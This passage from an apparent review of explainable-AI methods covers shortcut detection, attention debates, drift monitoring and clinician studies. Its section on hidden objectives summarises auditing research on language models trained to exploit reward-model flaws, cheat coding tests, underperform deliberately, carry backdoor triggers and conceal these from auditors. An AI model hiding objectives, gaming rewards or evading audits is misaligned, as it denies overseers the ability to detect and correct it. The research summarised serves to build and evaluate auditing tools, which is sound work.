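The test for unknown shortcuts was also harsh, because the engineer saw only images without the tag. A real hospital mark would appear in many of the images under review, just as "Posting" appeared in the message that LIME explained. Staff could improve their chances of finding it by generating explanations for many images from every ward and scanner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) replaces inspection by eye with a statistical test. The test divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution across a whole dataset and compares the rankings from three models. It should work better for a mark that always sits in the same corner than for one that moves around.

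Explanations based on named concepts have a different weakness. Adebayo and colleagues tested one such method, TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes in faulty networks and did not flag them in sound ones, but it missed the blur. It also failed to reveal the shortcut when the user supplied only medical concepts.

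*Hide and Seek* (2026) later trained networks on photographs with a shortcut planted at four different rates. The more a network relies on the shortcut, the less accurate it is on clean images, and the less weight a faithful explanation should give to the real concepts in the picture. One version of PCBM, a method that fits a readable model of concepts to a trained network, did the opposite on photographs of faces. The correlation between its weights on real concepts and the network's accuracy on clean images was −0.84, when it should have been strongly positive. The weights were largest when the planted rate was 100% and accuracy on clean images had collapsed, so a monitor that tracked them would have rated the worst network highest. On a second set of images, the correlation was −0.28, which could easily have been chance.

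Building the concepts into the model doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment that covered the part of an image showing a concept. Concept bottleneck models still output values for some of the covered concepts. In the knee example, this would be like reporting a bone spur from an X-ray with the spur blacked out. The model may have inferred the spur from the rest of the knee, but a doctor would assume it had detected the spur itself.

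### Attention weights and planted shapes in graphs

Many language networks contain attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input counts at a given step. Many researchers used these weights as ready-made explanations, and Chaszczewicz traces the dispute that followed.

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not an explanation. They found no consistent correlation between attention weights and two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of deleting a word. They also found that very different attention weights could give nearly the same output. In one example, a network read that John travelled to the garden and Sandra travelled to the garden, and then had to say where Sandra was. It put most weight on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. When the researchers moved the weight to the sentence about John, the answer hardly changed.

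Wiegreffe and Pinter argued the same year that Jain and Wallace's evidence was weaker than it seemed. On some of the datasets, a network with fixed, equal attention weights did about as well, so attention had little to explain. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights one case at a time, without showing that a single trained network would produce them all. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to do so, the alternative weights differed less from the originals and carried less useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter still did not conclude that attention weights are the only true account of a network's decision.

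Later papers disagreed about the tests. One pointed out that a low correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are nearly right. Another argued that the earlier papers had all used one type of language task, and that attention explains more in others. The dispute was hard to settle because no one knew which words the networks relied on. Sarpong and Commey describe a better test, in which researchers plant words that give away the answer, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an explanation ranks them near the top. Adebayo and colleagues report that when other researchers ran this test, the results depended on the task, the dataset and the kind of shortcut planted.

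Researchers who study graph networks have tested explanations against planted answers from the start. GNNExplainer was tested on random graphs with small patterns attached, such as a five-point "house". Each point's class depended on its place in the pattern, so a good explainer should recover the house.

Faber and colleagues showed in 2021 that even a planted answer can be wrong, because the network may not use the planted pattern. A network trained to tell graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B can learn to answer "A" unless it sees B. It then never uses pattern A, so an explainer is right not to highlight it. Likewise, a sepsis model could start from high risk and look only for signs of health, and a faithful explanation of its alerts would not list symptoms. If half of a planted house shape is enough to identify it, a faithful explanation may show only that half. An explainer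 can also match the planted answer without examining the network, for instance by always highlighting a point's nearest neighbours.

On three new datasets designed to avoid these problems, the two explainers built for graph networks did poorly. Gradient methods, which work on any neural network, had mixed results, and none did well on all three. The results of other comparisons Chaszczewicz reviews conflict. In one study, SubgraphX, another method designed for graphs, did best on one set of artificial data, but gradient methods beat it on three real datasets. Plain gradients did best overall in a test on ten real datasets, and SubgraphX did best in a test on different ones. The choice of network also changed the ranking.

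These comparisons give little support to the idea that an explainer designed for a task will be more faithful than a general one. A task-specific explainer may still be the only kind that can produce the right form of answer, such as a group of linked accounts. Chaszczewicz concludes that no method she examined is reliable for every task, and suggests treating an explanation as another black box unless it has a guarantee relevant to its intended use.

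### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output, and users have no known right answer to check them against. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they met this problem in their daily work. The researchers called for measures that would help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) consider it "virtually impossible" to choose between explanations without a known right answer.

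One response is to make the explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network so that different methods give more similar explanations of it, and lets developers control how much disagreement remains. Vascotto and colleagues average attributions from three different kinds of model trained on the same data. Both approaches would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Averaging over three models also doesn't explain the one the hospital uses. If only the deployed model relied on the hospital's tag, averaging would weaken the evidence of this.

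Elangovan and Ting found that the choice of method can even reverse a comparison between models. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, and compared each network's heat maps before and after the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlapped, where 1 means they were identical.

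| Network | AUC | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Among the models tested with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 to 0.404 when the researchers switched methods. A vendor could therefore report whichever method made its product look more stable, so Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method used.

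The title slightly overstates the case, because ResNet50V2 ranked last for stability with both methods, which suggests that stability depends partly on the model. A stable map is also not necessarily faithful to the model. The last stage of training changed the networks, so an accurate map may have had to change too, and the random-weights test shows that a map can be perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the model.

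### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model's fault may be a behavior that appears only in certain conversations, so there may be no single input to highlight. Marks and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such a behavior. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. The supposed flaws were odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Four teams of researchers who did not know about the behavior then investigated the model.

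Three of the four teams found the planted fault. The team that failed was the only one without samples of the training data, according to the NIST report on monitoring. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and people who know the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore repeated the game many times with AI agents as auditors. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they succeeded 42% of the time. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

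Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on an openly available one. Their version almost never revealed its objective under questioning, even when the automated questioner had been told what it was. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into features a person may be able to interpret. One feature was active where the model exploited a flaw, for example when it gave a country's population in brackets for no reason, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. The hospital tag example showed the same gap between finding known faults and finding unknown ones.

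*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of tools so far. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts helped most. The best of these, which had the model continue raw text outside any conversation, raised the rate to 58.0%. White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internals, helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

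White-box tools did help in particular cases. The agent found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, so the results partly reflect the ability of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and not only the tools.

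Black-box tools don't always do better. *AuditBench* cites another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. White-box explanations can also point to the wrong part of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied planted backdoors, in which a hidden trigger made a model answer in French. Some internal features had high attributions because they helped produce the French text, but changing them did not control the backdoor. A developer who wanted to remove the backdoor would have to treat the attributions as a list of candidates and test each feature by changing it.

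### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

A planted shortcut is usually stronger and simpler than a natural one. In the X-ray experiments, the tag appeared on every training image of one class and overrode all other features. A real model might use a scanner's mark only slightly, alongside real signs of disease. The mark might also be partly informative, as when portable scanners are used for the sickest patients. An explanation method that misses the strong, artificial shortcut is unlikely to catch a weak one on the same task, so a method's failures in these experiments are more informative than its successes.

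The results for the planted blur, which every method struggled to show, are the most discouraging and may also be the most realistic. Adebayo and colleagues cite a real hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the texture or contrast of the whole image, so this shortcut is more like the blur than the tag.

Planting a behaviour in a language model may make it artificially easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internals, whereas a fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% on models that learned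 it from example conversations and had the stronger training. In this harder group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is closer to a future model with a fault of its own, so the researchers recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of planted fault before relying on them.

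## Whether explanations warn that a deployed model is failing

The planted faults in those experiments were there from the start. A deployed model can also work well at first and fail later, as patients, equipment or working habits change. A monitor for that kind of failure has to raise an alarm when a change makes the model perform worse, preferably before many patients have suffered, and stay quiet when a change is harmless. Most experiments have tested whether explanations change when the data do, which is an easier requirement to meet.

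### Explaining the error instead of the score

Once the true outcome is known, software can divide a model's error among its features the same way it divides the score. A feature's share is negative if it reduces the error and positive if it increases it. Lundberg and colleagues did this with TreeSHAP for a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, using data on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features.

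In one test, researchers deliberately swapped the codes for rooms 6 and 13. The plot of the model's overall error over time didn't show the swap, but the plot of room 6's share of the error did. As a hypothetical example, suppose the average squared error is 900, a typical miss of 30 minutes, and knowing the room lowers it by 1. After the swap, the room code misleads the model and raises the error by 1 instead. The total rises from 900 to 902, a typical miss of 30.03 minutes, which would be hard to notice among the usual fluctuations. The room's share changes from −1 to +1, which is easier to see when plotted separately.

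The plot for general anaesthesia had a spike, which the researchers traced to a temporary fault in the hospital's data. They hadn't planted this fault, so it is better evidence than the room swap that the method can find new problems.

The method needs labels, which the hospital has the same day for procedure times but not for sepsis. Somebody also has to watch all the features, whereas for the room swap the researchers knew which plot to look at. If a hospital tested each of 2,185 features for a change at the usual 5% level, about 109 would set off an alarm by chance every time.

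### Explanation shift

A monitor that can't wait for labels has to compare explanations of the scores themselves. Mougan and colleagues call a change in the distribution of a model's attributions an explanation shift. For the hospital's sepsis model, their detector would work like this:

1. Compute attributions for old patients whom the developers kept out of the training data.
2. Compute attributions for this month's patients, using the same model.
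3. Mark each set of attributions as old or new, and train a second, simple classifier on half of them to tell which is which.
4. Test this classifier on the other half. An AUC near 0.5 means that it can't tell old from new, so the model is treating both groups of patients in the same way. The further the AUC rises above 0.5, the larger the shift.
5. Read the second classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions have moved.

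A linear model illustrates what monitoring Shapley values adds to simpler monitors. If f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃ and the three features are independent, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from its old average, aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

| Change in the data | Change in output | Change in attributions (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Input alarm | Output alarm | Attribution alarm |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
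| x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 2 | 0 | +2, −2, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only x₃ rises, by 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |

In the first row, the two effects cancel in the output but not in the attributions. In the second, the input monitor raises an alarm about a feature the model ignores, and the attribution monitor correctly does not. But the attribution alarm in the first row doesn't show that the model is failing. If the true outcome still follows 2x₁ + x₂, the model is as accurate as before, and a hospital that cares about accuracy would count that alarm as false.

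The attribution monitor might also react to x₃ if the features were correlated and it used conditional Shapley values.

Mougan and colleagues tested a harder case on artificial data, in which the outcome was the product of two features that each averaged zero. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution, but the two now had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each set, testing the features one at a time found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

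For a product of two independent features with zero averages, each feature's Shapley value is x₁x₂/2. When the features become correlated, the average of x₁x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2, so each average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. That is a fifth of the attribution's standard deviation, which a hospital could detect with about 400 patients in each group. But the model's output is x₁x₂ itself, and its average also rises by a fifth of its standard deviation, so someone who watched only the outputs would have seen the change just as easily.

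### Results against simpler monitors

The same lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compared the detector with seven others in two experiments. In the first, two features became increasingly correlated. In the second, a model trained on US income data from one ethnic group was applied to data with a growing share of people from another. The table gives the correlation between each detector's reading and the true size of the shift, where 1 means that the reading rises in step with the shift.

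| What the monitor compares | Features become correlated | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attributions (explanation shift) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Outputs, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Outputs, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Outputs, with a statistical test | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
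| The model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Explanation shift and the distance between outputs were the only monitors that did well throughout. Explanation shift did slightly better, but the distance between outputs needs much less computation. When a new group appeared, the simplest test in the table, which checks one input at a time, did at least as well as explanation shift.

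The first experiment also favoured attributions somewhat, because its outcome depended on a third feature unrelated to the shift. This feature adds noise to the output, but the attributions keep its effect in a separate column. Real models have many such features, so the advantage may well carry over to them. The poor result for the input classifier is less convincing. The detector in these experiments was a logistic regression, which can hardly pick up a change in correlation from raw inputs. If the input classifier was also a logistic regression, a more flexible one might have done far better.

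Mougan and colleagues used 2014 census data to train a model to predict whether a Californian's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. The detector's AUC was lowest for California, where only the year differed from the training data, and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status had shifted most. The detector's most practical use is naming the column that shifted, since an analyst can then check it. The ranking of places by AUC is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model's accuracy fell furthest where the AUC was highest.

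The researchers' claims for the method became more modest over time. In a 2022 workshop paper, Mougan and colleagues wrote that explanation shift can be a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than monitoring inputs or outputs. Their evidence was entirely synthetic, and their example of concept shift relied on a second model trained on new labels. In the later version, they say that the method can't detect concept shift and therefore can't predict a fall in performance.

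### Which part of a shift does the harm

Amazon and Google sell monitors that treat changing attributions as a possible sign of declining performance. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object that nobody knows when this sign is reliable, and that it doesn't explain why a model got worse. Their alternative, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), estimates how much each feature's shift has added to the model's error, without new labels.

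XPE first pairs new cases with old ones using optimal transport, a technique that finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between partners. It then gives each new case the label of its old partner. Next, it replaces some of the new case's features with the partner's values, recalculates the error, and repeats this for different combinations of features. The Shapley values of these errors show which features increased the error.

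The small sepsis model from earlier uses two signs, high lactate and fever. Suppose faulty equipment makes a healthy patient appear to have both. XPE pairs this patient with an earlier patient who had neither sign and no sepsis, so the borrowed outcome is 0.

| Readings left at their new values | Predicted risk | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 | 0.09 |
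| Fever only | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Changing lactate adds 0.08 to the error if it is changed before fever and 0.32 if it is changed after, an average of 0.20. Changing fever adds 0.03 if it is changed first and 0.27 if it is changed second, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the whole increase of 0.35. Lactate has the larger share, so the hospital would check the lactate analyser first.

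If instead the equipment works and the patient really has sepsis, the alert is correct and the true squared error is (1 − 0.60)², or 0.16. XPE would still use the healthy partner's outcome and report the same harm as before, because it assumes that the shift changed the readings without changing who is ill. Decker and colleagues prove that, given the right pairing, the estimated error is within 2ε of the true one if the error runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of each outcome changes by at most ε between a case and its shifted version. They think the assumption suits broken sensors and dirty lenses, which is reasonable, but it suits an influenza season badly because influenza changes who is ill.

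Their largest experiment used images, including chest X-rays, with eight kinds of artificial damage such as fog, speckles and added brightness. Because they had added the damage themselves, they could restore parts of an image and measure the true effect on the model's error. For the pneumonia X-rays, the correlation between XPE's values and the true effect ranged from 0.25 for fog to 0.79 for scattered bright and dark pixels. The simple difference between old and new attributions, which is close to what an attribution monitor tracks, never had a correlation above 0.08, so it gave almost no indication of where the damage increased the error.

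Another test removed the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked as most harmful and retrained the network. Afterward, 37% of the performance loss remained for handwritten digits and 96% for the pneumonia X-rays, so finding the harmful pixels did almost nothing to help repair the X-ray model.

The results for tables were much weaker. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average, as hospital software might. Across four datasets and two kinds of model, the correlation between XPE's values and the true change in error was 0.12 or less in seven of the eight cases and 0.43 in the other. A variant that uses the model's uncertainty in place of borrowed labels did somewhat better, with three of its eight correlations above 0.2. The attribution-based alternatives had correlations around zero. Both versions of XPE beat them on average, but on data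 like the hospital's, either would be a poor guide to how much a faulty column had increased the model's error.

### Explaining a change in the average score

Sometimes staff see a change, such as a rise in the average sepsis score, and want to know where it came from. *SHAPSHIFT*, by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2026), attributes parts of such a change to shifts in the make-up of the population, using subgroups defined by the branches of a decision tree.

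Suppose a decision tree predicts a risk of 2% for patients under 70, 5% for older patients with normal lactate, and 20% for older patients with high lactate. The share of older patients then rises from 30% to 50%, and among older patients, the share with high lactate rises from 20% to 30%. The average predicted risk rises from 3.8% to 5.75%. Changing the age mix first would add 1.2 percentage points, and changing it after the lactate share would add 1.5, so age's contribution is the average of the two, 1.35 points. The lactate share contributes the other 0.6.

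For a forest of trees, the method tries each tree and picks the one whose branches leave the least unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a new tree. Bewley and colleagues tested this on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged under 6% for every kind of model. To check the attributions, they reweighted the data so that one subgroup's share matched its new value, and measured how far the average prediction moved. The median correlation between the attributions and these measured changes was above 0.998, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two methods based on optimal transport.

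These results are strong, but they answer a narrower question than the hospital's. When alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose early in the pandemic, a method like this might have shown how much of the increase came from a sicker mix of patients, but it could not have shown whether the extra alerts were correct. The tree that explains the most is also not the only possible explanation, since another tree might explain nearly as much while dividing the patients differently.

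### Attributions that stay still while performance falls

An attribution monitor can also fail to warn that a model's performance has dropped. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained random forests and boosted trees on a consumer spending survey, three public datasets on credit and crime, and one artificial dataset. They added random noise to the test data and used TreeSHAP to compare the most important features before and after. In 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset, noise and model, the noise did not change which five features ranked highest. Four of the combinations show that this list followed performance only loosely.

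| Data and noise | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spending survey, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5 |
| Artificial data, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5 |
| Communities and crime, uniform | Boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4 |
| Artificial data, uniform | Boosted trees | 0.960 | 0.926 | 2 |

In the second row, the AUC fell by ten points, but the top five features stayed the same, in the same order. In the last row, the AUC fell by about three points and three of the top five features changed. For the spending survey, however, the model performed as well as before, so the unchanged list was correct. Zafar and colleagues count this as a limitation of TreeSHAP because it failed to reveal the drift, but a monitor that doesn't react to harmless noise would be useful in a hospital.

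In the most worrying result, the researchers distorted the age and race columns of the COMPAS data on reoffending. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged, rose from 38% to 70% in the group the study calls protected and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so someone watching that list would have seen no warning of the harm.

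These tests are evidence against monitoring a short list of top features. They are less informative about explanation shift, which compares the full distribution of attributions and might have detected changes that did not alter the feature ranking.

Zafar and colleagues propose a framework, FMMO, that combines several monitors and flags the model for an audit if any one of them raises an alarm. It uses the TreeSHAP lists, a classifier that looks for drift in the inputs, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model. The framework flagged the model in all 22 cases, including two in which the data had changed naturally during the pandemic. It also flagged the model for the spending survey with Gaussian noise, although the noise had barely changed either model's AUC. The study included no data without drift, so it can't show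 how often the framework would flag a model in an ordinary month. The imitation tree could be a particular source of false alarms, because small trees often change when refitted to a fresh sample of the same data.

### Whether explanations themselves decay

A monitor built on explanations also depends on those explanations staying faithful as the data change. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested this on a public dataset of card transactions. The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats easily separated transactions as suspicious. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 354,324 transactions and applied it to four later periods of 59,054 each. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted in each period, and tests found no sign of concept shift.

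To measure faithfulness, Ozechi set the five features that the explanation ranked highest to their typical values and recorded how much the model's score changed. The score changed many times more than it did for five random features, so the explanations picked out features that mattered. Over the four periods, the score change for the top five features fell from 3.49% of the score to 3.17%, a relative decline of 9.1%.

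Part of that decline may have occurred because the later transactions had more typical values in those columns, so replacing them changed the score less, even if the explanations were as good as before. Over the same periods, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20. The top five features' share of total attribution barely changed, going from 18% to 17%. For this model, monitoring how attributions were spread across features would have given little warning that detection was getting much worse.

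The study's more useful result is that the original model's explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones when Ozechi used them to describe the decisions of newly trained models. The gap did not grow over the four periods. An old explanation is therefore a rough guide to a new model, and a hospital that has to justify individual alerts should generate new explanations after every update. These results come from one dataset, one kind of model and one explanation method.

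### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

An alarm is most valuable if it comes early. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) write in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* that earlier work on attribution drift had not examined whether the alarm comes before the failure, or by how long. They studied this for networks that classify graphs.

Explanations were expected to change before accuracy dropped when a model could fall back on another input. Suppose a sepsis model can recognise the illness from either lactate or blood pressure, and the lactate readings slowly become useless. The scores stay accurate because blood pressure still works, but the attributions shift from lactate to blood pressure. If the blood pressure readings later fail too, the model fails with them, but the shift in attributions will already have given a warning.

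The experiments used artificial graphs with two such patterns, and 30 runs for each kind of change. The model and the explainer stayed fixed. The model gave sets of possible answers that should include the true one 90% of the time, and the researchers recorded failure when they no longer did. One alarm responded when the connections that originally mattered lost importance. A second, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, responded when importance moved between kinds of connection. The table gives the median number of time steps between alarm and failure, in runs of 130 steps.

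| Change to the graphs | First alarm alone | Either alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Important connections thin out | 9 | 14.5 |
| Important nodes disappear | 13 | 13 |
| Nodes disappear while harmless connections appear | 8 | 8 |
| Important connections pass through new nodes | −14 (late) | 8.5 |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 | 0 |
| Background connections increase | No alarm in 30 runs | Alarm in 29 of 30 |
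| Harmless change | No alarm in 30 runs | Alarm in 1 of 10 new runs |

Szandala and Raczkowski registered six predictions for the first alarm in advance, and all but the one for the fourth row held. They had also predicted that the first alarm would miss the growth in background connections, where the model failed in every run. The second alarm caught this but also gave a false alarm.

The warning depended on the model having a fallback. Of 30 models trained the same way, 18 were still accurate without the first pattern. When nodes disappeared, these gave a median warning of 29 steps. For the other 12, the median alarm came 3.5 steps too late. A hospital could run a similar check before deployment by removing lactate from its test data and checking whether the model is still accurate, but it would have to guess which input is likely to fail.

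Simpler statistics warned of the failure at least as early as explanations did. When the researchers set each monitor to give no alarm on the harmless change, a monitor that only counted connections gave its alarm 8 steps before the failure and 3 steps before the first explanation alarm. The count also reacted to the background connections. The explanation alarm's advantage is that it gives some information about what the model relies on, which a change in the graph alone does not.

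The researchers added gradual drift to real Bitcoin transaction data. Well-connected nodes vanished first, and then criminal transactions began to resemble legal ones. The first alarm based on explanations came a median of 27 steps before the model failed, and there were no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The competing monitors warned three to five steps earlier but raised false alarms in two or three of those 15 runs.

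The same data contain one real failure, in which the model began to miss the new criminal transactions after a darknet market shut down. None of the label-free monitors warned of it in any of the 15 runs. The researchers had excluded sudden changes from their claim, so this doesn't contradict their account of how early warning works, but the method has succeeded only on changes they made themselves. They also used the true labels to keep the mix of legal and criminal transactions constant, which a deployed monitor couldn't do.

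### The tests that are missing

For most hospitals and banks, a false alarm matters nearly as much as a missed failure. Suppose a sepsis model fails once in three years, and a monthly monitor always catches the failure but has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of the other 35 months. On average, it gives 1.75 false alarms for every real one, so staff look for a fault that isn't there after nearly two in three alarms. Among these experiments, only the graph study counted alarms on real data that had not drifted.

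Nearly all the other evidence comes from tabular data, so it is relevant to a sepsis model, but the methods remain largely untested on images like those the X-ray detector uses. The exception is XPE, which was tested on images with artificial damage. Mougan and colleagues treat the use of explanation shift on images and text as an open question. In most of the studies, researchers also chose the changes, such as added noise or a swapped code, and knew when each one began. Real drift can be slower, affect many features at once, and include concept shift.

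A hospital with a few years of records could run a better test without waiting for a new failure. It would rerun the model on those records month by month, compute the attributions as if the labels hadn't arrived, and note each alarm. It could then use the labels, corrected for treatment where possible, to find the months when the model's performance fell. If it also ran a monitor that tracked only inputs and outputs, it could see whether the attributions gave earlier warning and how many false alarms they added.

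## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Even a faithful, timely explanation prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts differently. The AI Act relies on this when it requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's outputs. Those overseers can have very different jobs. A doctor or nurse decides whether to act on one alert, usually knows the patient and has little time. A data scientist monitors thousands of scores for patients they have never met, to find out whether the model has a fault. Dhar and colleagues similarly distinguish operators, who know only the field, from developers, who know only the technology. Most controlled experiments on explanations have tested people deciding single cases.

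### Clinicians with a biased model

The experiment closest to the hospital's situation is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants online, across 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

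The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. That model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

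| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points | Correct judgements per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 76 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 77 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | 62 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | 64 |

Explanations recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without explanations, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses that patients didn't have.

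Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand what an explanation means. Here, they had to infer from a bright patch over the bones that the model was responding to age. Telling them in text that the patient's age had raised the score might have worked better, but the study tested only heat maps. It was also a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. Even so, the explanations had a better chance of helping clinicians catch errors in the study than they would in most hospitals, because real faults are rarely so blatant.

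### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its users accept 90% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They decide 83.6 cases correctly. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by five percentage points, users decide 87 cases correctly but catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the gain could have come entirely from greater agreement with the AI.

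In the hypothetical hospital, where only one sepsis alert in five is correct, staff who accepted alerts five percentage points more often would act on about one more of the month's 24 correct alerts and about five more of the 96 false ones.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted.

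On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

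Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants were told after every review whether they had been right, whereas a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert may not find out for days, or at all.

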